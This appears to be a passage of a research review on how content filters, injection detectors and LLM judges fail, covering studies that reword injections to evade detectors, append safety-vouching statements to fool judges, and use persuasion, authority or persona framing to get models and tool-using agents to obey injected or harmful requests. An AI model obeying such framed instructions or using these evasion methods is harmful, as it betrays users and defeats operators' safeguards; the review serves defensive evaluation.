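Harmless documents can change the verdicts of content filters as well. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application looks up documents related to a user's query and adds them to the prompt. The researchers tested five content filters on 6,795 harmful queries, giving each filter every query once alone and once with five passages from Wikipedia. Three of the filters were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-oss models, which the researchers prompted to do the same job. Because the passages were harmless, a reliable filter would have given the same verdict both times.

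On average the filters changed 10.9% of their verdicts, with individual filters ranging from 3% to 24%. Of these changes, 72% were from right to wrong, and the miss rate rose by 7.3%. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, and about nine in ten of its changes were from right to wrong.

A single passage changed nearly as many verdicts as ten did. From this, She and colleagues infer that length is probably not the main cause, which agrees with Biswas's control. The number of passages did affect the direction of the changes in some filters. For Llama Guard 4, the share of changed verdicts that went from right to wrong rose from 55.1% with one passage to 94.7% with ten. Relevance had no consistent effect. Passages chosen at random changed fewer verdicts than relevant ones for three filters and more for the other two.

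The researchers then tested filters that check a model's answers. Adding the passages to the query changed 8.4% of the filters' verdicts on answers that had stayed the same. The researchers labelled 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% replaced a right verdict with a wrong one.

These effects are much smaller than ProtectAI-v2's collapse in coherent text. The experiments are not directly comparable, because a filter can look for the openly stated subject of a harmful query, while a hijack has no harmful subject to find. She and colleagues also did not use neutral padding as a control, so they cannot show that the coherence of the passages made the difference.

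### How confident the misses are

The title *Confidently Wrong* refers to a measure that Biswas calls *severity*. It is the average, over the attacks a detector missed, of one minus the score:

S = (1/|M|) Σ (1 − pᵢ), summed over the missed attacks M

Here pᵢ is the score of missed attack i and |M| is the number of misses. If a detector misses three attacks with scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.006, the severity is 0.997. A value near 1 means the detector scored the missed attacks as almost certainly harmless. Biswas calculated the severity wherever there were at least ten misses. It was always between 0.99 and 1.00, although the miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%.

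Much of that constancy follows from how severity is defined. A missed attack has a score below the threshold t, so its severity must be above 1 − t. With the 86M model's threshold of 0.004, severity had to be at least 0.996. The corresponding minimum is 0.972 for ProtectAI-v2 and 0.979 for the 22M model. Biswas points this out and also reports, as a more informative check, that the missed attacks had mean scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, two to thirty times lower than the threshold.

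Some operators send messages with borderline scores to a person or a slower detector. Most of these missed injections would not reach that second check, because their scores are well below the threshold, among the safest.

Biswas also argues that the usual test of confidence hides such misses. A detector's scores are *calibrated* if they match the frequency of attacks, so that about 20% of messages scoring 0.2 are attacks. The usual test sorts all messages into groups by score, measures the gap between the mean score and the share of attacks in each group, and averages the gaps. The 86M model's average gap on documents with harmful instructions was 0.062, which looks good.

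But the test set had 60 attacks among 838 documents, so a detector that gave every document a score of 0 would have an average gap of 60/838, or 0.072. A value of 0.062 is only slightly better. Biswas derives the general rule that if a detector confidently misses m attacks among N messages, those misses can add at most m/N to the average gap, so they affect the average less when attacks are rarer.

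His alternative is to calculate the gap for attacks alone, comparing their scores with 1. On the same scores this gives 0.907. The figure exposes the failure, but it doesn't measure calibration in the ordinary sense. A detector that couldn't tell attacked documents from clean ones would be perfectly calibrated if it scored every document 0.072, the share of attacks, yet its error on attacks alone would be 0.928. So a high value may mean only that the detector is bad at finding attacks, which the miss rate already shows.

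### An LLM judge, and text addressed to it

Biswas also tested an LLM judge to see whether only small classifiers had this weakness. He asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, whether each text contained a prompt injection. The score was the probability the model assigned to "yes" relative to "no" as its next word. He set the threshold using the same harmless prompts as before.

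The judge missed 31.2% of the direct attacks, fewer than any of the classifiers, but 80.5% of the hijacks. Yet its AUROC on hijacks was 0.909, which means it would score a randomly chosen document with a hijack higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 91% of the time.

The two results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while the miss rate also depends on the threshold. The judge gave hijacks higher scores than clean documents, but most of those scores were still below a threshold set on other texts. It flagged only 0.1% of the clean documents instead of the intended 1%, so there was room to lower the threshold. Biswas therefore attributes the judge's misses entirely to the threshold, whereas the classifiers' scores for hijacks and clean documents overlap too much for any threshold to separate them.

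He doesn't quite establish that, because he reports no miss rate for the judge at a threshold reset on clean documents, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a low miss rate. If every hijack scored just above 91% of the clean documents and below the remaining 9%, the AUROC would be 0.91, but a threshold that allowed 1% false positives would catch no hijacks. The judge's real scores are unlikely to be that extreme, but how many hijacks it would catch at a usable threshold is unknown.

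The result also comes from a single prompt. Fomin gave another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, four prompts for judging the same texts. Depending on the judging prompt, the model caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections and flagged between 0.5% and 18.9% of harmless prompts. The prompt that caught 93% also flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails, which made it unusable for screening email. Larger judges may do better. GPT-4o missed only 11.8% of attacks in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, although the attacks were different.

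A judge follows instructions, so an attacker can address it directly. Biswas tested the simplest form of framing, a short statement vouching for the content as safe. He appended it to about 210 attacks and compared the miss rates with and without it.

| Detector | Missed without the statement | Missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 70.8% | 80.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 55.7% | 4.3% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 68.1% | 18.6% |

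The statement fooled the judge fairly often but not reliably. With it, the judge missed 31 attacks that it had caught before and caught 10 that it had missed. The classifiers caught many more attacks with the statement than without it. Prompt Guard 2 caught 108 that it had missed before, ProtectAI-v2 caught 104, and neither missed any that it had previously caught.

Biswas attributes the difference to vocabulary. The added statement is full of commands and other wording typical of injections, so it makes the text look more like an attack to a classifier that responds to surface form. On this reading, the classifiers' improvement isn't a sign of robustness. They also flag harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. On a set of 339 such prompts, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 46.0% and the 86M model 19.2%, while the judge flagged 2.9%.

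The result also fits Meta's description of Prompt Guard 2 better than it fits the idea that the model screens for harmful content. The statement added no harmful subject matter, but it raised the 86M model's mean score from 0.029 to 0.353.

A believable pretext therefore does not affect all detectors the same way. An assurance that makes a judge less likely to flag a text can make a classifier more likely to flag it, at least if it is phrased as an order. Biswas did not test whether running both together would catch text written to evade one of them, and an attacker who knew about both could word the assurance differently.

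### Evading the detector against being obeyed

A missed attack does no harm if the protected model ignores it. Biswas therefore asked two open models with no other defence, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to summarise each of the 210 documents containing attacks. For some kinds of instruction, a program checked the output for a visible sign of compliance, such as a reply in the wrong language. For the rest, another language model judged whether the model had complied. He subtracted from the compliance rate the rate at which the models behaved the same way on clean documents, which was close to zero.

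The 7B model carried out 41% of the attacks and the 3B model 43%. An operator most needs to know how many attacks both get past the detector and work. Against the 3B model, 23% of the same attacks did both when Prompt Guard 2 (86M) was the detector, and 29% did when it was ProtectAI-v2.

Multiplying the miss rate by the compliance rate assumes that whether an attack passes the detector is unrelated to whether the model complies with it. These counts can be used to test that assumption. For the 86M model, 0.557 × 0.43 is 0.24, and the measured rate is 0.23. For ProtectAI-v2, 0.681 × 0.43 is 0.29, which matches the measured rate. The detectors seem to have missed attacks that work about as often as those that fail.

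Biswas then reworded 91 of the attacks to look more ordinary to the detectors, and ran both tests again with the 3B model. The miss rates rose sharply, but the model obeyed far fewer of the reworded attacks. The last column for the originals is an estimate, because he does not report how many of these 91 both passed the detectors and worked on the model. The estimate is the product of the two rates, which assumes that they are independent, as they roughly were in the larger set.

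| Detector and version of the attacks | Missed by the detector | Obeyed by the model | Missed and obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), originals | 59.3% | 38.5% | about 23% (estimated) |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), reworded | 98.9% | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| ProtectAI-v2, originals | 64.8% | 38.5% | about 25% (estimated) |
| ProtectAI-v2, reworded | 86.8% | 19.8% | 16.5% |

The rewording helped the attacks get past the detectors, but the share that got all the way through fell (last column). The first column alone would suggest that the rewording had nearly defeated Prompt Guard 2.

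That decline is less certain than the absence of a rise. The 95% intervals for the reworded attacks are 8.8% to 23.1% for Prompt Guard 2 and 8.8% to 24.2% for ProtectAI-v2. Their upper ends are close to the estimates for the originals, which are also uncertain. Biswas calls the rates for the reworded attacks a lower bound because a more determined attempt would probably do better. But he selected the versions with the lowest detector scores, so casual rewording would presumably evade detection less often.

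Biswas argues that compliance dropped because wording that looks innocuous to a detector also softens the instruction for the model. That is plausible, but he measured the drop on one small open model from 2024, and its size may depend heavily on the model. A more capable model might understand a softened instruction and obey it, or it might be better trained to ignore instructions found in documents.

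The trade-off also depends on the detector's original miss rate. Let m be the share of original attacks that the detector misses and c the share of original attacks that the model obeys. If detection and compliance are independent, the original attacks succeed at a rate of m × c. Rewording can at best raise the miss rate to 100%, and the success rate is then c′, the compliance rate for the reworded attacks. So rewording can raise the success rate only if c′ is greater than m × c, meaning that compliance stays above m times its original rate.

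Prompt Guard 2 missed 59.3% of the originals, so the reworded attacks had to keep more than 59.3% of their original compliance rate to succeed more often. They kept 40%. Rewording failed to raise the success rate partly because the detectors already missed most of the original attacks. If a detector missed only 10% of the originals but was just as weak against rewording, rewording would raise the success rate from about 4% to about 15%.

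There is a hint of this in the results for individual kinds of attack. Prompt Guard 2 missed only a third of the scam instructions in the larger set, and the 3B model followed 61.5% of the original scams among the 91 attacks. At those rates, roughly 20% of the original scams would have both got past the detector and worked. After rewording, 38.5% did both. But each kind had only 13 attacks, so the difference is between about three successes and five.

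## Benchmark comparisons of filters across kinds of framing

Biswas had only 13 attacks of each kind to compare after rewording. Benchmarks that sort attacks into categories cover more kinds of framing with more prompts. But most use different requests in each category, so a gap between two categories may come from the requests rather than the framing.

### AttackEval and its simulated filters

Wang (2026), in *AttackEval*, compared ten categories of prompt injection, with 25 hand-written prompts in each. The target was a simulated assistant meant to answer only questions about email and protected by one of three filters. The loosest filter matches keywords common in injections. The middle one adds patterns for role-play, encoded text and changes of topic, and the strictest also checks for tasks unrelated to email, manipulative language and fictional settings. The table shows how many of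 the 25 prompts passed each filter in five categories that involve tone or framing and, for comparison, in the category of blunt overrides.

| Category | Passed the loosest filter | Passed the middle filter | Passed the strictest filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Emotional appeals | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Threats | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Fictional settings | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Blunt overrides | 9 | 6 | 6 |
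| Assigned personas | 17 | 7 | 3 |

Wang reports that at the strictest setting, 0.44 of the emotional prompts and 0.48 of the flattering ones passed, against 0.24 of the blunt overrides. In counts, 11 emotional prompts passed and 6 blunt overrides did. With so few prompts, the 95% interval for the difference between those two rates runs from about −6 to +46 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

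The results for persona prompts show why the table should not be read as a ranking of framings. These prompts passed the loosest filter more often than any other category shown here and the strictest filter least often. Most of the drop in their pass rate occurred at the middle filter, which has patterns for typical role-play phrases. So the pass rates largely reflect which patterns the filters contain, and Wang wrote both the filters and the prompts.

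*AttackEval* counts any prompt that passes the filter as a success, so with no filter every category would have a 100% success rate. The whole target system was a set of rules, so the experiment did not test whether a model would comply with the prompts. It therefore cannot support Wang's explanation of the results for emotional prompts, which is that models are trained to be helpful. The experiment also included no harmless messages, so the published rates do not measure how often a filter that looks for manipulative language would flag messages from upset customers.

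The highest figure in the paper, a 97.6% success rate for a combination of two techniques, did not come from a test at all. Wang calculated it from the success rates of the separate techniques:

P(combined) = P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂ + ε

Here P₁ and P₂ are the separate rates, and ε is a bonus of 0.04 to 0.14 meant to reflect how well the techniques complement each other. For the top pair, with separate rates of 0.76 and 0.44, the formula gives 0.87 before the bonus. That is the chance that at least one of two independent messages, one using each technique, gets through. But a single message that uses both techniques has to avoid the rules for both. If avoiding one set of rules were independent of avoiding the other, the message would pass 0.76 × 0.44, or 33%, of the time. The true rate could be higher or lower, and nobody has measured it.

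### What matched pairs would add

A comparison like Wang's could not isolate the effect of framing, even with thousands of prompts, because the emotional and blunt prompts also differ in what they ask for, in length and in vocabulary. Any of these differences could change whether a filter flags a prompt.

Matched pairs remove most of these differences. The experimenter writes each of n requests in both versions and counts the requests whose verdict changes. If b requests pass only in the emotional version and c pass only in the blunt one, the effect of the change in wording is

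difference = (b − c) / n

Requests that pass in both versions, or in neither, don't affect the difference in pass rates. Suppose 6 of 25 requests pass when worded bluntly, and the same 6 plus 5 others pass when worded emotionally. The difference is 20 points, the same as Wang's, but it can no longer come from the choice of requests. Biswas's two-by-two test used this design when it moved an instruction into a document.

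### Familiar prompts and new ones

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) reports much larger differences from tests of ten real, openly available content filters on 1,445 prompts. He took 1,300 of the prompts from public collections and wrote the other 145 for the study. Just over half of those 145 set a request in a professional context, such as corporate security work or academic research.

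Two of his diagrams contrast 91% accuracy on public prompts with 24% on new ones without naming a model, but no single filter in his results had both scores. The 91% matches the public-prompt score of Qwen3Guard-8B, the largest version of Alibaba's filter, which scored 33.8% on the new prompts. That 57-point fall was the largest of any filter. The closest match for the 24% is NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B, which scored 24.1% on the new prompts and 64.8% on the public ones.

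Accuracy is a poor measure here because 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A filter that passed every prompt would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of about 32 points unrelated to framing or novelty.

The last two columns of the table give estimates, based on Young's totals, of how many harmful prompts each filter caught in each set. The estimates are ranges because he does not report how each filter did on the 10 harmless new prompts.

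| Filter | Accuracy, public set | Accuracy, new set | Harmful prompts caught, public set | Harmful prompts caught, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

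Llama Guard 3 caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both the public and new sets, so its 26-point fall in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts. Qwen3Guard did get worse at detecting them, catching nine in ten of the harmful prompts in the public set but only about a third in the new one.

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have been trained on some of the public prompts, but says he cannot prove it. The suggestion is plausible. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) criticises public attack collections, including one that Young used, for relying on dated, repetitive templates that many detectors already recognise. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a newer filter, discloses an overlap of at least 21% between the filter's training data and one public benchmark.

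Familiarity probably isn't the main explanation, though, because the filters did poorly on some of the public prompts. Pooled across filters, the error rate was 9 to 28% on the openly harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, but about 55% on two public collections of jailbreaks.

The new set also helps separate the effect of novelty from that of framing, because 20 of its prompts were blunt (10 direct overrides and 10 openly dangerous requests). If the filters failed on these too, novelty would be the more likely cause. Young's table of errors by category omits them, but his other results allow an estimate. Nine filters averaged about 37% accuracy on all 145 prompts in the new set, and about 15% on the 105 prompts in the five categories he lists. Their average accuracy on the remaining 40 must then have been about 92%. Those 40 are the 20 blunt prompts, 10 prompts about mental-health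 crises and 10 harmless ones.

The filters apparently caught most of the blunt prompts, even though those prompts were new. This estimate assumes that both tables cover the same nine filters, and it conflicts with one of Young's captions, which gives detection rates of 3 to 50% for the new categories. If the estimate is right, the prompts the filters had trouble detecting were the ones in professional or ambiguous settings.

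That still does not show that the framing made the filters miss harmful requests, because some of these requests are not clearly harmful. The prompts that a filter was supposed to refuse include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed and a plea for a late refund after a death in the family. A content filter that passes either one has arguably worked correctly, since the first is an ordinary safety question and the filter has no access to the shop's refund policy. Young reports close agreement between the people who labelled the prompts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but people can agree on a label that a filter's developer would reject.

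Business framing had the highest error rate, at 96.8% over 28 prompts. The filters passed these prompts as safe in 87.3% of cases, and in most of the rest they presumably gave no usable verdict, which also counted as an error. Two filters answered prompts instead of classifying them in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses, and some of those answers contained the harmful material that the filter was supposed to block.

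### Why filters catch most published jailbreaks

A month later, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) came to a more reassuring conclusion in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They ran 417 harmful requests through ten published jailbreak methods, aimed at seven protected models, and applied six filters, most of which checked both the prompt and the model's answer. For nearly every method, at least one filter could detect the attack. They single out the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as an LLM judge. Both mostly caught between 70% and 100% of the jailbreak prompts before the protected model saw them.

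Prompt Guard's share of that result doesn't show that it can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, because it also flagged essentially all of the 417 harmless prompts that the researchers had matched to the harmful ones by topic. One possible reason is that it used a broad label, which Meta dropped from the next version. False positive rates were much lower on harmless prompts from other sources. Jacob and colleagues measured 2.9% for the same detector, and *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports 0.6% for one called PromptGuard, possibly a later version.

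The result for o3 is more meaningful because it flagged only 14% of the harmless prompts, though that is still too many for most applications. Llama Guard flagged 6%, and it caught between about a third and all of the jailbreak prompts, depending on the method and the protected model. If an operator runs only one of the six filters, the attacks it misses get through even if another filter would have caught them.

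Xin and colleagues also conclude that natural-sounding attacks survive filters longest, citing one method as an example, but their own tables support this only weakly. For most of the protected models, that method got past the six filters less often on average than two others, which split up or encode the request. Their more general observation that filter-evading attacks tended to work less well on the protected model is probably sounder. Biswas found the same trade-off when he reworded injections.

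Filters could catch most of these jailbreaks and still miss most of Young's professional prompts because a published jailbreak usually states a plainly harmful goal and surrounds it with unusual text, and a filter can react to either. Many of Young's prompts have neither. In the study by Xin and colleagues, filters flagged harmless questions about the history of bombs and the Nazi party, which fits this explanation. A filter that relies on alarming words will flag harmless questions that contain them and miss harmful requests that do not.

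The filters also differed. Young tested no reasoning model like o3, and his filters made errors on more than half of the public jailbreaks too. Most of these jailbreak methods were designed to get past a model's safety training, with no filter in place. High detection rates for them are weak evidence of how well a filter would detect attacks written to evade it.

### Newer and commercial filters

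Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) provide the most useful of the 2026 comparisons, *BELLS-O*. They tested 33 systems from 17 developers, none of which employs them. They built their own jailbreak set by applying nine groups of techniques to the same 720 requests, 100 of them harmless. Differences between the groups therefore cannot come from the choice of requests, so the design is much closer to a matched one than Wang's or Young's. One group covers framing, including personas, claimed authority and hypothetical settings. But each request received only one technique from that group, so the set is less suited to comparing kinds of framing.

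The harmless requests matter most because the researchers wrapped them in the same jailbreak techniques as the harmful ones. A filter that blocks them is probably responding to the technique rather than the request. The table compares results on plain requests with average results on jailbreak sets, but those averages also include three collections from other sources, so the two halves of the table are not matched.

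| System | Plain harmful requests caught | Plain harmless requests flagged | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless requests in jailbreak form flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard (commercial detector) | 89.6% | 20.3% | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 89.5% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 74.0% | 0.0% | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Ministral 3B as judge | 92.9% | 1.7% | 74.4% | 29.3% |

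Lakera Guard caught the most jailbreaks of any system, but it also flagged four in five harmless requests written in jailbreak form, so it was evidently reacting to the form. The other dedicated jailbreak detectors all flagged more than 25% of such requests, although Prompt Guard 2's figure came from one set, whose harmless prompts were all versions of the same sentence. The form affected the judges too. GPT-5.2 flagged almost no plain harmless requests but about one in six of those in jailbreak form.

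Jailbreak wording did not noticeably reduce detection by the two larger judges, but Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, caught 74% of the jailbreaks compared with 93% of the plain requests. Within a model family, newer or larger versions mainly raised fewer false alarms and did not catch more attacks. GPT-5.4, for instance, flagged 12.5% of the harmless requests in jailbreak form and caught 86.4% of the jailbreaks, both lower rates than GPT-5.2's. All the judges used the same short prompt, which asked whether the text was harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 10 points more accurate on plain requests with a longer prompt, so its detection rates here are probably too low.

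Placing a request in ordinary text had the opposite effect on some detectors to wrapping it in a jailbreak. Waibl and colleagues put harmful requests among harmless questions and answers, and three injection detectors (PIGuard and both Prompt Guard models) caught fewer than 7% of them. This resembles Biswas's result with coherent documents, but the failure is less serious because content filters, rather than injection detectors, are meant to catch such requests. Lakera Guard caught 92% and LLM Guard caught 52%, but they also flagged 41 to 64% of the harmless requests in the same position.

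PIGuard caught 92.1% of prompt injection attacks, with 0.3% false positives. No judge caught more than 69.2%, but the judges' prompt asked about harm rather than injection. PIGuard's score also comes from two public collections, and *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* lists one of them among those too easy to test modern detectors properly.

In other tests, attack techniques raised the scores of some newer filters and lowered those of others. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* compared filters on S-Eval, a benchmark that contains harmful requests both plain and rewritten with attack techniques. YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B scored 0.81 on the plain requests and 0.95 on the rewritten ones, and the paper's own filter rose from 0.71 to 0.80. SingGuard-2B fell from 0.68 to 0.63, and Shieldstral-1.0-3B from 0.73 to 0.61. A higher score on the rewritten requests may mean only that the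 filter recognises the techniques, as Lakera Guard seems to. At least 10% of the rewritten set also overlaps with the training data of the paper's own filter.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 filters on prompts drawn partly from the same benchmark. The best filter for prompts, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.6% of the harmful ones and flagged 9.1% of the harmless ones. Its F1 score was 91.2%, compared with 66.5% for Llama Guard 4. These results may overstate the filters' accuracy, because all the harmful prompts came from S-Eval and all the harmless ones from real conversations with chatbots. A filter could therefore separate them partly by their source, the kind of shortcut Fomin found easy to learn.

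Of the ten attack strategies in *TRACE*, encoding the text weakened the filters most, and in *BELLS-O* the filters did worst on text drawn as ASCII art. Both techniques hide the request from the filter, which framing does not do. None of these 2026 benchmarks separately tests professional pretexts like Young's, so it is unclear whether newer filters handle them any better.

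## Experiments on whether framing makes the protected model comply

A framed request that passes a filter works only if the protected model complies with it. Four groups of researchers have tested this step by sending framed requests to a model without a detector, so their results measure compliance, not detection.

Two of the groups studied jailbreaks. The other two tested whether someone other than the user could give orders to agents, which are models that can use tools to send email or move money.

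### Persuasion experiments at the University of Pennsylvania

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven principles of human persuasion, popularised by the psychologist and co-author Robert Cialdini, also work on a language model. For each principle, the researchers wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt that matched it in length, tone and context. The prompts asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. The researchers ran each combination of principle, request and prompt version 1,000 times, for 28,000 conversations in all. The model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

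In a larger set of 70,000 conversations covering other insults and drugs, the average increase in compliance was 28 percentage points instead of 39. A pilot with the larger GPT-4o gave weaker results because that model often complied or refused regardless of the prompt. Meincke and colleagues now describe this study as preliminary.

All seven control prompts for the drug request asked for the same drug, yet compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. For the insult request, it ranged from 2.1% to 90.4% across the controls. Wording that the researchers meant to be neutral therefore changed the outcome as much as any principle did, and how much a principle seems to raise compliance depends heavily on its control. The control for authority, for instance, cited a person with no expertise, so the comparison doesn't show how citing an expert differs from citing nobody.

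*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are all reasoning models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Every prompt asked for help making one of six regulated substances. There were 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total. The models complied with 35.3% of the control prompts and 51.3% of the persuasive ones. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19 of them.

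| Principle | What it appeals to | Control | Persuasive | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deference to experts | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | Consistency with earlier conduct | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | Praise and goodwill | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | Limited time or supply | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% | 19 |
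| Unity | A shared identity | 23% | 45% | 22 |

The effects varied a lot with how the researchers worded each principle, so the table isn't a ranking of them. Liking is the closest of the seven to courtesy, and it had one of the two smallest effects.

Judging by the example that Meincke and colleagues publish, the control for commitment was the request alone. The models complied with it 47% of the time, more often than with the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity or unity. A persuasive prompt can therefore get more compliance than its matched control and still do worse than the plain request. Matched controls are the right comparison for isolating the effect of a persuasion principle. But a defender who wants to know whether persuasion makes attacks more dangerous also needs the comparison with the plain request, and on these figures the answer is mixed.

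The absolute rates are also less alarming than they look, because Meincke and colleagues deliberately chose substances for which the models complied only some of the time. The 35.3% figure is therefore not a typical rate of compliance with dangerous requests, and persuasion may have much less effect on requests that a model refuses firmly. The rates also seem to include partial answers. A news report on the study, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), describes them as the share of requests with which the models complied "in some capacity". An LLM judge graded the answers, and its grades correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters.

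Meincke and colleagues give two reasons why the effect of persuasion shrank from about 40 points to 16. The earlier model was smaller and did no reasoning, and the earlier study included the insult request, which they call easier. Their figures don't support the second reason. In 2025 persuasion raised compliance by 39 points for the insult request and 38 for the drug request, so dropping the insult request should have made little difference.

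The newer models sometimes identified the persuasion in their reasoning. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance "plummets" when this happens, so they had to make some prompts subtler. The 16 points therefore measure the effect of persuasion that the researchers had adapted to these models. Cruder attempts would presumably have raised compliance less, or lowered it.

### Legitimate-looking requests and blunt commands

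*Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (Buskila, 2026) compared framing with plain insistence. MedGemma-4B is a small medical model with about 4 billion parameters, and its documentation lists kinds of advice it should not give. Buskila wrote 50 questions for each of five of these kinds and put each question to the model in six versions, repeating each version three times, for a total of 4,500 answers.

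The model complied with 29.0% of the unaltered questions. Two framings that made the request look legitimate raised this to 53.1% and 43.7%. Two blunt commands to answer gave 32.7% and 32.1%, and neither rise was statistically significant. Buskila points out that a filter for obvious override phrases would catch the blunt commands but miss the more effective framings. This worry is reasonable for detectors such as Prompt Guard 2, which looks for explicit attempts to override instructions, though Buskila did not run one.

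There are large differences between topics behind these averages. Overall compliance was 4.7% for questions about skipping emergency care and 83.2% for questions about combining drugs. On drug combinations, the framing that appealed to an authority lowered compliance from 87.3% to 50.7%. Buskila attributes this to the wording, which asked the model whether it agreed with a claim and so invited it to disagree. If so, this version changed the question as well as the framing, and its results on other topics don't isolate the effect of framing either.

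The study also counted some harmless responses as compliance. A correct warning against a dangerous drug combination counted, for example, because the documentation reserves such verdicts for clinicians.

The grading is also a problem, because Buskila's three automatic judges all agreed on only 36.1% of the answers. The judges were a language model (the source of the rates above), a set of text patterns, and a classifier that tests whether one statement implies another. The order of the six versions depends partly on the judge, though Buskila argues that it holds under all three. The most effective framing came first or second under every judge, but the pattern-based judge ranked one of the blunt commands second and the appeal to authority last, below the unaltered questions. So the effect of the strongest framing seems fairly secure, but the claim that blunt commands do almost nothing depends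 on the judge. Both results come from one small model and may not apply to larger ones.

### One injection in four framings

In both jailbreak studies, the request came from the user. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested framing in indirect injections instead. The agent, which used GPT-4o mini, repeatedly chose a tool, read the output and decided what to do next.

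Rashidi wrote 20 scenarios, each with an ordinary task for the agent and an injected instruction in the output of the first tool. Each instruction appeared in four framings, with the same action and target. The neutral framing gave the instruction without a reason. The authority framing presented it as official and urgent, the helpful framing as a benefit to the user, and the persona framing as part of a new role for the agent. An attack succeeded if the attacker's target appeared in a real tool call, such as in the address line of an email.

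| Framing | Successes out of 20 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 | 25% | 11–47% |
| Helpful | 11 | 55% | 34–74% |
| Authority | 12 | 60% | 39–78% |
| Persona | 15 | 75% | 53–89% |

Rashidi reports no statistically significant differences, but compared each framing only with authority. The closest to significance was neutral, at p = 0.054. Rashidi did not test the widest gap, between persona and neutral. Fisher's exact test, which Rashidi used for the other pairs, gives p ≈ 0.004 for this gap (15 successes against 5). A cautious correction for having picked the widest gap among six possible pairs multiplies this by six, giving about 0.02. The evidence that framing matters here is therefore stronger than Rashidi's summary suggests.

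It is still a small experiment on one model, with one style of wording for each framing. The Pennsylvania controls show that another writer's neutral version might do better, or another persona version worse. Rashidi also notes that the injections that never worked in the authority framing tended to ask for actions unlike the user's task. This can't explain the gaps between framings, because all four used the same scenarios, but it does mean that the rates depend on which tasks the researcher chose.

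If a detector missed every neutral injection, GPT-4o mini would carry out 25% of them. The model obeyed the authority framing 60% of the time, so a detector would have to miss only 42% of those injections for the same share to succeed (0.42 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25), assuming that passing the detector and being obeyed are unrelated. A bland injection may therefore gain nothing overall from being harder to detect, which agrees with the fall in compliance that Biswas measured after rewording. The helpful framing is more worrying because it contained none of the override vocabulary that keyword rules look for, and the model still obeyed it more than half the time. An injection can therefore be both hard to detect and often obeyed, although Rashidi's experiment included no detector to confirm this.

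Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out none of the 20 injections in the authority framing, the only framing Rashidi tried on it. In nine of those scenarios it called no tool, so it never saw the injection. It called at least one tool in the other eleven and ignored the injected instruction every time. With only eleven cases, the true compliance rate could still be as high as about 26%.

Haiku 4.5 is also one of the three models that the Pennsylvania researchers persuaded, and it complied more often under all seven persuasion principles. A model can apparently be persuaded by its own user and still ignore instructions in a tool's output, so the jailbreak results are a poor guide to how an agent will treat a framed injection.

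### Agents that talk to an impostor

Rashidi's agents read a single injected instruction, but a real attacker may be able to hold a conversation. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated payment, shopping, messaging and other apps, with access to a fictional user's money and accounts. GPT-5.4 played an attacker who wrote to the agent while posing as someone the user might trust. The attacker could not alter the agent's system prompt or the output of its tools. The researchers wrote 160 tasks in Chinese and 160 in English, with advice from anti-fraud specialists.

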